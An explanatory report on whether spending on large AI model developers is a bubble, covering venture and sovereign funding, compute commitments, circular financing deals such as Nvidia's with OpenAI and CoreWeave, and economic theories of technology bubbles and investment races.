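# Is investment in large AI models a bubble? Venture funding, circular financing and the survival of model developers

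## The question and how AI model developers are funded

A model developer is a company that trains large general-purpose AI models and sells access to them. The largest independent ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China are smaller. Frontier developers are the few whose best model ranks among the strongest at a given time.

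Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, AI model developers have raised and committed sums far beyond their revenue, and much of the money has come from the firms that sell them chips and computing. The spending extends well beyond the developers. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs model that implies about $765 billion of AI-related capital spending in 2026 and about $1.6 trillion a year by 2031. Investors and regulators therefore ask whether this is a bubble, roughly a period in which assets trade well above what their likely future income is worth.

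### Who pays whom

AI model developers get money from customers and investors. Individuals buy monthly subscriptions, and businesses buy them for their staff or pay a fee each time their own software sends a request to a model. Investors include venture capital funds, which pool other people's money to buy stakes in young companies, and sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of states. At a New York Fed (2026) advisory meeting in May, members remarked that the sovereign funds' presence changes both how much capital is available and who can absorb losses.

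Developers spend a large part of this money on computing, which they mostly rent. The hyperscalers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, run the largest data centres. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave are newer, smaller firms that rent out AI chips and usually borrow to buy them. Alphabet and Meta also train their own models and can pay for them from other profits, so funding is mainly a problem for independent developers. Hyperscalers and neoclouds buy chips, mainly from Nvidia. Banks and bond investors lend to the companies that build and equip the data centres. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, put the largest American banks' exposure to technology firms, data-centre builders, private lenders and utilities involved in this financing at close to $1 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026).

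Some AI developers also get money from their own suppliers. In circular financing, a supplier funds or guarantees a customer that then buys the supplier's products. Vendor financing is the older and narrower form, a loan from the supplier to pay for its goods. *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (Minevich, 2026) describes how chipmakers invest in AI companies that buy their chips, cloud providers invest in developers that commit to spending billions on their services, and lenders then finance data centres against those commitments. The standard example, which the economics writer Noah Smith discusses in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (Smith, 2025), is Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would fill the resulting data centres with Nvidia chips.

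Circular financing of this kind cannot pay for itself, because money leaves the loop on every turn for construction firms, power companies, chip factories and salaries. Customers, outside investors or the suppliers' profits from other business have to replace that money.

### Why the capital comes before the revenue

A developer pays for a training run, the weeks or months of computing that produce a model, before it can sell the model. It then has a limited time to earn the cost back, since a rival's better or cheaper model can take its customers. Each answer the finished model gives also uses computing, so costs rise with use, including use by people on free plans. A conventional software company, by contrast, can serve another customer for almost nothing. Wang and Chen point out that a company with fast-growing revenue can therefore still be overvalued, if computing costs use up its margin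 or customers do not stay.

Developers must also pay researchers years before their work brings in revenue. Their longest-lasting obligations come from computing contracts. A data centre takes years to plan, connect to the grid and build, and builders want a signed customer before they borrow. Developers therefore reserve capacity based on revenue forecasts, and they owe money for capacity they cannot use if the forecast is too high or turn customers away if it is too low. Members of the New York Fed panel discussed this mismatch between the capital firms are spending now and revenue that may arrive late, and asked how long current financing can sustain it.

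### Equity, debt and compute commitments

A developer raises equity by selling new shares. If an investor pays $10 billion for a tenth of a company, the company's post-money valuation, which includes the new cash, is $100 billion. This figure applies the price of the newest shares to the whole company. Private investors often negotiate protections that make valuations hard to compare between companies. Shareholders cannot demand their money back, so if the business disappoints, their shares lose value but the company can continue until its cash runs out.

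Debt works differently because the borrower owes interest and repayment on set dates, whatever its revenue. A lender who is not paid on time can force a default. A bond's yield, the yearly return a buyer earns at its current price, rises when buyers doubt they will be repaid.

A compute commitment is a contract to buy or lease a stated amount of computing over several years. Like debt, it fixes payments in advance, but it brings in no cash, and most of the obligation stays off the balance sheet until the supplier delivers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reported that leases, contracts and guarantees at seven companies had grown faster than their recorded debt, which EconoTimes put at more than $800 billion in mid-2026. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, explain that the $3 trillion is an undiscounted maximum,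 which the Fed itself called "not directly comparable with on-balance-sheet debt", so it is not a hidden debt almost four times the recorded amount. From the companies' filings, they calculated that most of it consists of the firms' own leases and orders, and about 4% is guarantees for other companies.

Announcements are weaker still, because they aren't binding. Two months after Nvidia and OpenAI announced their $100 billion plan, Nvidia told its shareholders there was "no assurance" of a definitive agreement, according to Global Finance's *AI's Financial Circle Game*.

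### Three questions inside one

"Is it a bubble?" can mean that the companies are overvalued, that firms are building too much capacity, or that the financing is fragile. Central bankers already distinguish at least two of these. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, warned in November 2026 that disappointing AI returns could set off a large fall in share prices and, separately, that complex financing makes it harder to judge who might default on whom, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026). The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) raises all three concerns, citing very ambitious earnings expectations, rising debt, and circular financing that "is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

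A good business can still be overvalued. Minevich notes that Nvidia lost nearly $2 trillion of market value, over 30%, in the six weeks after its record high on 6 October 2026, while remaining highly profitable. The fall shows that the price can drop this far without the business collapsing. It does not prove that the October price was wrong, especially as Jensen Huang, Nvidia's long-serving chief executive, resigned during those weeks.

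Overbuilding depends on whether the machines earn their cost before they wear out or go out of date. Wang and Chen write the condition for one year as

$$\text{AI revenue}_t \;\ge\; \frac{\text{CapEx}_t}{L} + \text{Opex}_t + rK_t$$

Here CapEx is the spending on equipment and buildings, L their useful life in years, Opex the cost of power, cooling, staff and upkeep, K the capital invested and r the return that investors require on it. L has a large effect on the annual cost. According to UBS's *Should recent AI financing deals be a cause for concern?*, from October 2025, a site drawing one gigawatt of power costs $50–60 billion, of which Nvidia receives about $35 billion. The Nvidia equipment alone costs about $5.8 billion a year if it lasts six years, and $11.7 billion a year if it lasts three. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton, quoted in Global Finance, argues that AI chips last one to three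 years while companies spread their cost over five or six. If he is right, reported profits overstate what the sites earn.

Excess capacity can still be worthwhile. In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers then needed. Their investors lost heavily, but the internet later used the network.

Financing is fragile when a modest disappointment would leave someone unable to pay. CoreWeave is the clearest current case. In October 2026 the yield on its bonds due in 2031 passed 16%, a level that traders treat as a sign of distress, and Reuters reported a nearly 63% chance of default within five years. Lenders doubted its debts even though, according to Minevich, Nvidia had already agreed to buy its unsold capacity through 2032. By contrast, a hyperscaler that builds too much with its own cash wastes shareholders' money without causing a default.

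Circular deals connect the three questions. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on an Ohio campus for OpenAI. This exposes Nvidia to what financiers call wrong-way risk, because if OpenAI became insolvent, Nvidia would lose a large customer and owe that customer's rent at the same time.

### The main positions

Michael Burry, the hedge fund manager who profited from the 2008 collapse in US housing, is the best-known advocate of the view that spending and valuations have outrun any revenue likely to follow. Before he closed his fund in November 2025, he held put options, which gain when a share falls, on a million Nvidia shares worth about $187 million, according to Quartz. In his first essay after that, summarized by Fortune (2025), he called the boom a "glorious folly" and cast Nvidia as the new Cisco, the network-equipment maker whose shares soared and crashed with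 the dot-com companies. In *The Heretic's Guide to AI's Stars Part III*, Burry (2026) described demand for Nvidia's products as strong but concentrated in a few buyers, whose own needs reflect "a training and benchmarking phase that will not last". By November 2026 his attention had moved to how those buyers account for the cost of their chips, according to *Michael Burry Says Nvidia Has Bigger Problems Than Jensen Huang* (Duprey, 2026). Rana Foroohar of the *Financial Times* focuses on the financing instead. In *This is the problem with the circular AI economy*, Foroohar (2026) considers what would follow if the "Jenga tower" of Nvidia's vendor financing fell.

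Others hold that the demand is real and the deals are ordinary business. Longport's *On time performance! "Big Short" battles NVIDIA, the "AI bubble" debate begins* quotes Huang, who then ran Nvidia, telling investors in November 2025 that "from our vantage point, we see something very different" from a bubble. He had an interest in denying a bubble, but he could also see Nvidia's orders, which outsiders could not. The Swiss bank UBS supported the argument with figures. The $35 billion that Nvidia stood to receive from OpenAI's first gigawatt came to about 13% of Nvidia's projected 2026 revenue, and Nvidia would reinvest perhaps $10 billion of it in OpenAI, with later instalments depending on progress in earning money from AI. The four largest technology companies would have $203 billion of cash left in 2025 after their capital spending. Leading AI shares traded at about 35 times expected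 earnings, compared with about 60 times for internet leaders in the late 1990s. UBS conceded that parts of the industry were weaker.

The cash-flow part of that case has weakened most. A month after UBS wrote, the Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, still distinguished AI firms from dot-com companies on the grounds that the AI firms had earnings and little debt, according to Yardeni Research (2026). By October 2026, borrowing for advanced computing had passed $680 billion for the year, against $130 billion in all of 2023. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), published by the Chinese outlet Yicai, reports that the Fed now says the hyperscalers' cash flow limited their need to borrow "at least until this year". In the Fed's autumn survey of market contacts, 87% named AI as a major risk to financial stability, up from 50% in May, according to *美联储金融稳定报告预警AI相关风险* (赵, 2026).

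A third group agrees that there is a bubble but expects it to leave something useful behind. Minevich is optimistic about what AI will do for economies over the long run, but much less so about "the financial engineering around it". He expects a wave of distressed and underused data-centre projects between 2028 and 2031. The usual theory behind this view comes from the economist Carlota Perez, who argues that new technologies tend to pass through a phase of financial exuberance that pays for their infrastructure before the economy learns to use it. Burry partly agrees, since his essay credits "manic folly" with making the United States a centre of innovation. The argument is weaker for chips than for fibre, because unused fibre could wait years for traffic, while an idle chip loses much of its value within a few years. Buildings, grid connections and trained staff would last longer, and the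 models themselves might too, but a crash this decade would probably leave less working equipment per dollar invested than the telecom crash did.

Wang and Chen judge each layer of the industry separately instead of giving a single verdict. They find the leading chipmakers best supported, with realized revenue, high margins and identifiable customers. Cloud companies have strong balance sheets but may be spending for fear of losing customers and earning little in return. Data centres can outlast the assumptions used to finance them. Developers are growing rapidly but have "unusually uncertain unit economics", meaning it is unclear whether each sale makes money. Wang and Chen think the bubble risk lies mostly in highly valued private developers, thin-profit applications and speculative data-centre projects. This classification rests on judgement, because they apply a framework to existing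 evidence and make no new estimates. A further difficulty, which they partly acknowledge, is that chipmakers sell to the fragile layers, so chip revenue falls too if developers cut their orders. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies financial bubbles, told Global Finance that in such a case Nvidia would survive but its valuation might drop severely "as their order book collapses".

### Evidence for each question

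People who hold these positions disagree about facts as well as forecasts, and different sources bear on different parts of the dispute. Economic theory can define a bubble and explain why new technologies so often come with one, but it cannot confirm or date one by itself. The best sources on fragility are contracts and securities filings, which set out who owes what to whom, and tallies of guarantees and borrowing, which show the size of the exposure. Venture funding records show what investors paid and how few companies received the money. They bear on overvaluation only indirectly, because they give the price investors paid but little information about a company's income.

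Company accounts and customer surveys are the best evidence on whether the new capacity will find buyers who pay enough. Share prices and bond yields reflect investors' current beliefs about value and default, which can be wrong in either direction. Railways, telecoms and the dot-com companies provide past examples of weak demand, overvaluation and default, but there are only a handful, and people remember them partly because they ended badly. How many model developers survive depends on all three problems, since running out of customers, willing shareholders or lenders may be enough to make a developer fail.

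## Economic theory: what a bubble is and how new technologies produce one

To call a model developer overvalued is to compare its price with some other number. Economists use its fundamental value, the payments that owners can expect from the company, discounted to today for time and risk:

$$F_0=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{E[D_t]}{(1+r)^t}$$

Here D is what owners receive in year t, including the proceeds of a sale in the final year T. E[D] is the average of the possible payments, each weighted by its probability. The discount rate r is the yearly return investors require for the risk they take. At a rate of 12%, an expected payment of $112 a year from now is worth $100 today. A bubble is the amount by which the price exceeds the sum of these discounted expected payments.

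### What a $1 trillion price implies

Suppose investors pay $1 trillion for a developer that will distribute nothing for ten years. At the end it either succeeds, with probability p, and is worth V, or it fails and is worth nothing. In trillions of dollars, the price is fair if

$$1=\frac{pV}{(1+r)^{10}},\quad\text{so}\quad V=\frac{(1+r)^{10}}{p}$$

At 12% a year, $1 trillion has to grow to about $3.1 trillion. If the chance of success is 10%, one outcome in ten has to supply all of that money, so success must be worth about $31 trillion. Other assumptions give very different answers:

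| Chance of success | 8% discount rate | 12% discount rate | 16% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $43 trillion | $62 trillion | $88 trillion |
| 10% | $22 trillion | $31 trillion | $44 trillion |
| 25% | $9 trillion | $12 trillion | $18 trillion |
| 50% | $4 trillion | $6 trillion | $9 trillion |

Nobody can observe the probability, and analysts disagree about the rate. An optimist who assumes a 50% probability and an 8% rate needs a $4 trillion company to justify the price, while a sceptic who assumes 5% and 16% needs one twenty times larger. A company worth $31 trillion at 25 times its yearly profit would earn about $1.2 trillion a year. Today's shareholders' stake alone must be worth that $31 trillion. If the developer pays for its computing by selling new shares until they own half of it, the whole company has to reach $62 trillion.

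### Ten developers and one winner

Suppose there are ten such developers, and everyone knows that exactly one will succeed and that each has a 10% chance. Each is worth $1 trillion, and together they are worth $10 trillion, which is the value today of a certain $31 trillion in ten years. A decade later, nine are worthless, a loss of $9 trillion, but an investor who held all ten has earned exactly the 12% a year implied by the original prices. A shakeout, a sharp fall in the number of firms while an industry's output keeps growing, can therefore happen even when the original prices were fair.

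Prices can also be too high before any developer fails. If ten developers were each valued at $2 trillion and a single winner would be worth $10 trillion, buyers would be paying for a 20% chance of winning in each. Those chances would add up to 200%, but they cannot exceed 100% if only one developer can win. This check is hard to apply in practice because several developers may share the market, or competition may pass most of the gains to customers and leave no winner.

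A crash does not prove that there was a bubble. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, a 2019 study of technology booms, Goldfarb and Kirsch distinguish investors who were fooled from investors who made a reasonable bet that turned out badly. Shares in the radio company RCA fell from $568 in 1929 to $15 in 1932, and either explanation fits those prices. A bubble also doesn't have to end in a crash. The economist Robert Shiller (2014) calls the metaphor of a sudden and final burst misleading, since the stock market booms that ended in 1929, 2000 and 2007 all revived within a few years.

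### Learning about an uncertain technology

Uncertainty about growth can by itself raise a company's fair price. Suppose a company's earnings will grow for ten years at either 0% or 20%, with equal odds. Each dollar of earnings becomes $1 or $6.19, an average of $3.60. Certain growth of 10% would give $2.59. If investors can spread the risk by owning other assets, the uncertain company is worth more, because compounding raises the good outcome more than it lowers the bad one.

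In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, Pástor and Veronesi (2009) used this idea to explain booms and busts without assuming that investors are irrational. A new technology starts on a small scale, and investors watch its results to learn how productive it is. Good results raise expected earnings, and share prices climb. Once the whole economy is likely to adopt the technology, a disappointment would hurt every company and household, so investors can no longer protect themselves by owning other shares. They demand a higher return for bearing that risk, which lowers share prices even though the news about the technology is good.

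In 50,000 simulated histories of such an economy, only about 2% ended in wide adoption of the new technology. In those, the new firms' market value relative to their capital rose and then, on average, fell for about five years. Historians study those cases, so they find a bubble in every technological revolution, but investors at the time could not tell which history they were in.

Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the original code and found that the share price itself falls only in the simplified version, where the economy decides on adoption once, on a fixed date. Just before that date, a little good news can change the decision from never adopting to adopting now, so all the added risk arrives at once. If firms can adopt at any time, each piece of good news brings adoption only slightly closer, and higher earnings outweigh the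 gradual rise in risk. Market value relative to capital still declines, but only because capital grows faster than the share price.

Their market evidence supports the same conclusion. In the 2009 theory, prices fall while profits are still improving, but the profitability of dot-com companies fell along with their share prices. For companies held by AI-focused funds, prices and profitability rose together from October 2022 to December 2025. Nvidia's shares fell in autumn 2026 despite its high profits, which looks closer to the 2009 pattern, but Nvidia is only one company, and high profits are different from rising expectations of profit. A simpler version of the learning account still holds, in which uncertainty justifies a high price until bad news about earnings justifies a lower one.

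### Disagreement and the resale option

A buyer may also pay more than he thinks an asset is worth because he expects to sell it to someone who will pay even more. Wang and Chen write the price as fundamental value plus a bubble component, and show that fully rational investors would hold the bubble component only if they expected it to grow at the required return. At a required return of 12%, a $100 billion bubble must grow to $112 billion on average within a year. If it has a 20% chance of bursting, it must reach $140 billion if it survives, to make up for that risk.

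Scheinkman and Xiong (2002), in *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles*, object that this kind of bubble requires an asset that lasts forever and prices that investors expect to explode. Their explanation requires only that investors disagree and that something hinders short selling, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price.

Suppose two groups of investors both think a share is worth $100. They will interpret next year's news differently, and one group will then value the share at $120 and the other at $80, with equal odds of either group being the optimists. The optimists will buy the share for $120, so today's owner is sure of being able to sell at that price. Ignoring interest, the share costs $120 today, although nobody thinks its future payments are worth more than $100. The extra $20 is the value of the option to resell. Without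 short selling, the pessimists cannot push the price down.

In Scheinkman and Xiong's full model, investors disagree because each group is overconfident in its own source of information. The bubble grows with this overconfidence and with the volatility of the underlying business, and it comes with frequent trading. A tax on trades shrinks the bubble only slightly, by about a tenth in their calibration for a tax above 1%.

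Until 2026, this obstacle was nearly absolute for independent frontier developers, because their shares did not trade publicly. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 removed part of it. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026) reported a base offering of 980 million shares and a first-day value of roughly $1.75 trillion, so the new shares were only about 5% of the company. Pessimists can now sell short if they find shares to borrow. *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles* (Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong, 2003) shows why it matters when the float, the number of tradable shares, is small. Insiders usually agree not to sell for some months after a listing. During this lock-up, a few optimists can set the price for the whole company, and when it ends more shares need buyers. A later version of the paper notes that in the dot-com crash, internet valuations collapsed at the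 same time as the expiry of many lock-ups greatly enlarged the float.

### Copying others and fear of falling behind

One reason sensible people copy each other is that they learn from what others do. In *Herding through booms and busts* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2023), investors each hold some of the clues about the quality of a new technology and also watch how much others invest. If the early clues happen to be too favourable, heavy investment looks like confirmation and attracts more, until results expose the mistake. *Wall Street and Silicon Valley* (Angeletos, Lorenzoni and Pavan, 2007) describes a loop between companies and markets. Traders treat total investment as a clue to profitability, while firms invest more when they expect high share prices. In AI, a hyperscaler's larger spending plan may raise its suppliers' shares even if the plan itself rests on the market's optimism.

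The other reason is relative wealth. Stanford GSB (2007) summarizes work by Peter DeMarzo, Ron Kaniel and Ilan Kremer, in which investors fear "being poor when everyone around them is rich". The cost of living in a community depends partly on what the neighbours can pay. In a hypothetical town that cannot build more houses, everyone has $1 million and a house costs $1 million. The neighbours put their money into a new technology. If it succeeds, they each have $2 million and houses cost $2 million. If it fails, they each have $500,000 and houses cost $500,000. A resident who invests with them can afford a house either way, while one who keeps the $1 million can afford two houses if the technology fails but only half of one if it succeeds.

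A cautious person may therefore join the boom even if failure is more likely than success. In the three economists' model, rational and risk-averse investors can put so much into a risky technology that its expected return turns negative, and this overinvestment grows with the risk. Fund managers face a similar incentive if their clients compare them with an index full of AI companies. The theory explains why investors who doubt the boom stay invested, but it is hard to test because their reasons can't be seen in prices.

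### A race in which everyone overspends

Companies can also invest too much when their shares are fairly priced. Suppose two developers compete for a market worth $100 billion. Each can spend $20 billion or $45 billion. The bigger spender wins, and equal spenders each have an even chance. Developer A's expected profit is then:

| | Rival spends $20 billion | Rival spends $45 billion |
|---|---|---|
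| A spends $20 billion | $30 billion | –$20 billion |
| A spends $45 billion | $55 billion | $5 billion |

Whatever the rival does, A earns more by spending $45 billion, and the rival reasons the same way. They end up with $5 billion each, although each would have made $30 billion if both had held back. If the first round produces no winner, neither developer can recover what it has spent, so each again chooses between quitting, which earns nothing, and spending another $45 billion for an expected gain of $5 billion. Each decision looks reasonable when it is made, but after two rounds they have spent $180 billion on a $100 billion prize.

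Recent papers on AI races study a harsher version of this. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do most work a human can. If almost the whole prize goes to the first firm, waiting loses its value, and firms deploy early even when the expected outcome, allowing for risk, is negative. A catastrophe would harm a firm equally whoever caused it, so that harm does not affect the firm's decision. Sharing enough of the prize with the losers would end this kind of race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on the older theory of patent races and separates three reasons firms move fast, which are the contest for the prize, impatience, and disregard for the danger they impose on others.

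Both papers concern physical or social danger, and their results apply only partly to finance. An ordinary loss falls on the firm that overspent, so it still discourages racing. A funding freeze that hit every developer would be more like the shared catastrophe, because a firm could not protect itself by spending less.

Some data suggest that developers take much of their business from each other. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), competition from other products would by itself reduce a frontier model's market share by about 92% (2.56 log points) in its first year. Newer models from rivals account for four-fifths of the loss. A developer that spends to win those customers gains more than the industry does, which encourages overinvestment. However, inventors capture only part of the benefit of an invention, so economies normally invest too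 little in innovation. Morck, an economist at the University of Alberta, argues that manias help to correct this shortfall and are essential to lasting prosperity.

### Goldfarb and Kirsch's four conditions

These mechanisms explain how a bubble can arise, but not which technologies will have one. Goldfarb and Kirsch studied 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, including many that never produced a boom, and checked their findings on 30 more recent ones. They found four conditions that make a bubble more likely: uncertainty about who will profit and how, "pure-play" companies whose fortunes depend on the technology, novice investors, and a story that aligns people's beliefs. None of the four is necessary, and having all four does not guarantee a bubble.

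Electric lighting illustrates these conditions. Charles Brush's arc lamps amazed Cleveland in 1879, when nobody yet knew how such a business would make money. But the city's business elite financed his company privately, and its shares rarely changed hands. In London, where small investors could trade cheaply and settle their accounts every two weeks, shares in companies using the same lamps boomed and fell in 1882.

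Goldfarb gave AI an 8 on the pair's scale from 0 to 8 when he spoke to the journalist Brian Merchant in late 2025, according to *Heuristics for assessing how much of a bubble AI is in*, a post on the forum LessWrong. No independent frontier developer had listed its shares at that point.

Uncertainty remains high, but it is now less about whether customers want the product than about who will profit from it and whether growth will last. In March 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson described record spending arriving together with record revenue, an exception to Carlota Perez's pattern of building first and earning later. Anthropic's revenue had doubled in two months. The profit could still go to chipmakers, cloud providers, model developers or the firms that build on their models, and growth can slow quickly. By the end of November, OpenAI's annualized revenue had been roughly flat for two months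 at about $50 billion, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026), though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

The pure-play condition has changed the most. Investors could already buy shares in Nvidia or CoreWeave, but *Updating our AI bubble call*, from mid-2026, notes that exposure had been limited while xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI were private. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June, but its rocket and satellite businesses make it a poor pure play. Anthropic is a much clearer pure play.

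The evidence for an influx of novices into AI is weaker. By 2000, investors with less than five years in the business were making 40% of venture investments, up from 10% in the early 1990s. Participants in the LessWrong discussion thought novice involvement in AI looked more like 1998 than the peak of 2000. Public listings make it easier for inexperienced people to invest, but they don't show that many have done so. Goldfarb and Kirsch also treat experienced investors as novices if they enter an unfamiliar field and overestimate its resemblance to what they know. Some of the banks and state funds now financing developers may fit that description.

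The shared story clearly exists, since AI executives say that AGI will soon transform most work. Critics on LessWrong object that the story may be true. If AI automated most jobs within a few years, today's investment would make sense even with little current revenue. The four conditions can't be used to test whether the story is true, because they measure how persuasive it is and how many people can act on it. The valuation formula can't be used to test this either, because a large enough promised payoff can justify almost any price. For example, a 1% chance of a $310 trillion payoff supports the same $1 trillion price as a 10% chance of $31 trillion.

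### What theory leaves open

Wang and Chen relate this difficulty to the economist Eugene Fama's argument that every test for mispricing also tests the analyst's own model of what the price should be. If a developer looks expensive, investors may be wrong, or the analyst may have left out a real opportunity or chosen the wrong discount rate. Statistical tests for explosive price growth have the same limit, because they cannot show that the growth was unjustified.

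The theories lead to different predictions, however. If investors are only learning, prices should fall when the outlook for earnings worsens. If a race is the problem, accounts should show companies spending heavily for low returns, even where their shares are fairly priced. If disagreement is holding a price up, trading should be heavy and the price should weaken as more shares become available. Insiders' lock-ups allow a test of this because investors know the expiry dates in advance, and the end of a lock-up does not change a company's future earnings. A fall in Anthropic's shares around those dates, without bad news about the business, would therefore be evidence that a shortage of shares had kept the price too high.

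## How circular deals work, and which ones have been signed

Contracts and securities filings, unlike share prices, can show to some extent whether a developer could pay for its computing without its suppliers' help. Headlines often don't distinguish between an announced plan, a signed contract and a payment, though in AI the differences have been very large.

### The forms of circular deal

In the simplest circular deal, a supplier buys equity in its customer, which then spends some or all of the cash on the supplier's products. Nvidia does this on the largest scale of any chipmaker. Nvidia (2026) reported $99 billion of equity investments in its results for the quarter to 26 July 2026. Some secondary sources give $94 billion, the sum of the balance sheet's $42.8 billion of marketable shares and $51.2 billion of mostly private holdings. That sum omits $5.0 billion of shares that Nvidia lists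 under other assets and cannot sell until after December 2027.

The comparable total in January was $40 billion. Over the next six months Nvidia bought $42.4 billion of shares, sold $7.2 billion and recorded $23.7 billion of gains, so about three-fifths of the growth was new money and the rest came from higher valuations. It had also committed to invest another $25 billion, subject to conditions. Its purchases over the nine months to late October reached $58.1 billion, nearly as much as it spent buying back its own stock, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Some of this money went to firms that finance data centres, so the total overstates what Nvidia has invested in its own customers.

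Cloud providers invest in developers in a similar way, but they can pay partly in credits, which the developer can spend only on the provider's cloud. Semafor reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had received only a fraction of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in cash and much of the rest as credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Credits cost the provider little more than electricity when it has idle servers, but when its servers are full, using the credits displaces paying customers.

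A chipmaker can also give a customer warrants, which are rights to buy its shares at a fixed price. If that price is one cent, the customer gets the shares almost free, and the warrant works as a discount that grows with the chipmaker's share price. In the quarter to July, Nvidia itself received warrants, which it valued at $824 million, to buy shares in publicly traded companies. Nvidia does not name the companies in its note on the warrants.

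A supplier that guarantees its customer's rent or debt pays nothing at signing but promises to pay if the customer defaults. The landlord can then borrow at a lower interest rate because a stronger company backs the tenant. On a $10 billion construction loan, a cut from 9% to 6% would save $300 million a year. Before its Ohio deal for OpenAI, Nvidia had guaranteed at most $3.5 billion of data-centre leases for neoclouds, and those firms had put $712 million into escrow to cover part of the risk.

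Suppliers also promise to buy capacity that their customers fail to sell. Nvidia made such a promise to CoreWeave in September 2025, initially worth $6.3 billion, and in the quarter to July 2026 it made this a standard arrangement with selected neoclouds. The neoclouds buy Nvidia's equipment, and Nvidia commits to rent computing from them, typically for six years. A neocloud that finds a better-paying customer can withdraw the capacity, which reduces Nvidia's commitment and may entitle Nvidia to a share of the revenue. Otherwise, Nvidia pays for the capacity. These commitments totaled $36 billion in July. In effect, Nvidia insures these customers against weak demand. It records the chip sale at the start, while any cost of the insurance comes over the following years.

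Nvidia still provides ordinary vendor financing alongside these deals. It usually expects payment shortly after delivery, but it has given some customers with strong credit ratings between 90 days and a year to pay for large data-centre orders. Customers owed it $63.1 billion in July, up from $38.5 billion in January. Part of the increase reflects higher sales, and Nvidia attributes part to the longer terms.

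### A $10 billion example

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products. Suppose also that the chipmaker's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the goods, is 75%, as Nvidia's was in the July quarter. The chips cost $2.5 billion to make, so the chipmaker reports $10 billion of revenue and $7.5 billion of gross profit. Since the $10 billion it invested has come back as revenue, it has in effect exchanged $2.5 billion of production costs for a stake in the developer.

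The chipmaker's gain depends on what its stake turns out to be worth and whether someone else would have bought the chips. The table excludes tax and overheads.

| Eventual value of the stake | Gross profit on the chips | Gain or loss on the stake | Total result | Compared with selling the chips to another buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $7.5 billion | +$10 billion | +$17.5 billion | +$10 billion |
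| $10 billion | $7.5 billion | $0 | +$7.5 billion | $0 |
| Nothing | $7.5 billion | –$10 billion | –$2.5 billion | –$10 billion |

If the chips would otherwise have gone unmade, the chipmaker risks only $2.5 billion for a stake that cost $10 billion on paper, which makes the deal tempting. If another customer was ready to buy the chips with cash, the chipmaker gave up a $10 billion sale, so the stake cost it the full $10 billion.

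Nvidia reported supply constraints in its July filing, which suggests that the last column was closer to the truth in 2026. When chips are scarce, a circular deal mostly changes who gets them and adds little to total revenue, because someone else would have bought them. When demand weakens, the same deal creates revenue that would not otherwise exist, so it distorts sales figures most when investors most need accurate ones.

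The developer rarely spends everything on its investor's products. If it spends a share s of an investment I, and the chipmaker's gross margin is m, the chipmaker's net cash cost is

$$I(1-ms)$$

For a chipmaker with a 75% margin, a $10 billion investment in a customer has a net cost of $2.5 billion if all of it returns as orders, and $6.25 billion if half does. Higher margins make funding customers cheaper, so a highly profitable chipmaker has an unusually strong incentive to do it.

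### Nvidia and OpenAI

Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent on 22 September 2025, under which Nvidia "intends to invest up to $100 billion" in OpenAI (Nvidia, 2025). Nvidia would pay in stages as OpenAI deployed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026. The letter did not oblige Nvidia to invest. Ten weeks later, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the companies had still not completed a definitive agreement. By then, analysts had estimated that the plan could bring Nvidia up to $500 billion in revenue, according to Fortune (2025).

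A smaller, simpler share purchase replaced the plan. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a funding round in which Nvidia would invest $30 billion, with no schedule of payments per gigawatt. Huang said the following month that the $100 billion investment was probably no longer on offer, because OpenAI was preparing to list its shares. Nvidia's July accounts show $31.0 billion of net additions to its private holdings over six months, but that figure covers every private company it invested in, so it does not show how much OpenAI had received.

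In late July 2026, news emerged that Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee for an OpenAI data-centre project in southern Ohio. Nvidia's shares had fallen 4.5% by late morning, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the proposed guarantee then fell to "less than $120 billion", and that the companies signed for $105 billion on 17 August. The drop in the share price may have encouraged the reduction, although neither company has said so.

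The signed contract is narrower than the headlines suggested. SB Energy, backed by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, will build and own the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. OpenAI has agreed to take about 8 gigawatts, with the first 800 megawatts due by 2028, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). Nvidia's guarantee covers 4.25 gigawatts, and Nvidia has an option to support the rest.

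Nvidia owed nothing under the guarantee on signing day. The guarantee takes effect in nine steps as each part of the campus opens, beginning in Nvidia's fiscal year 2029, which starts in early 2028. It shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent and ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.

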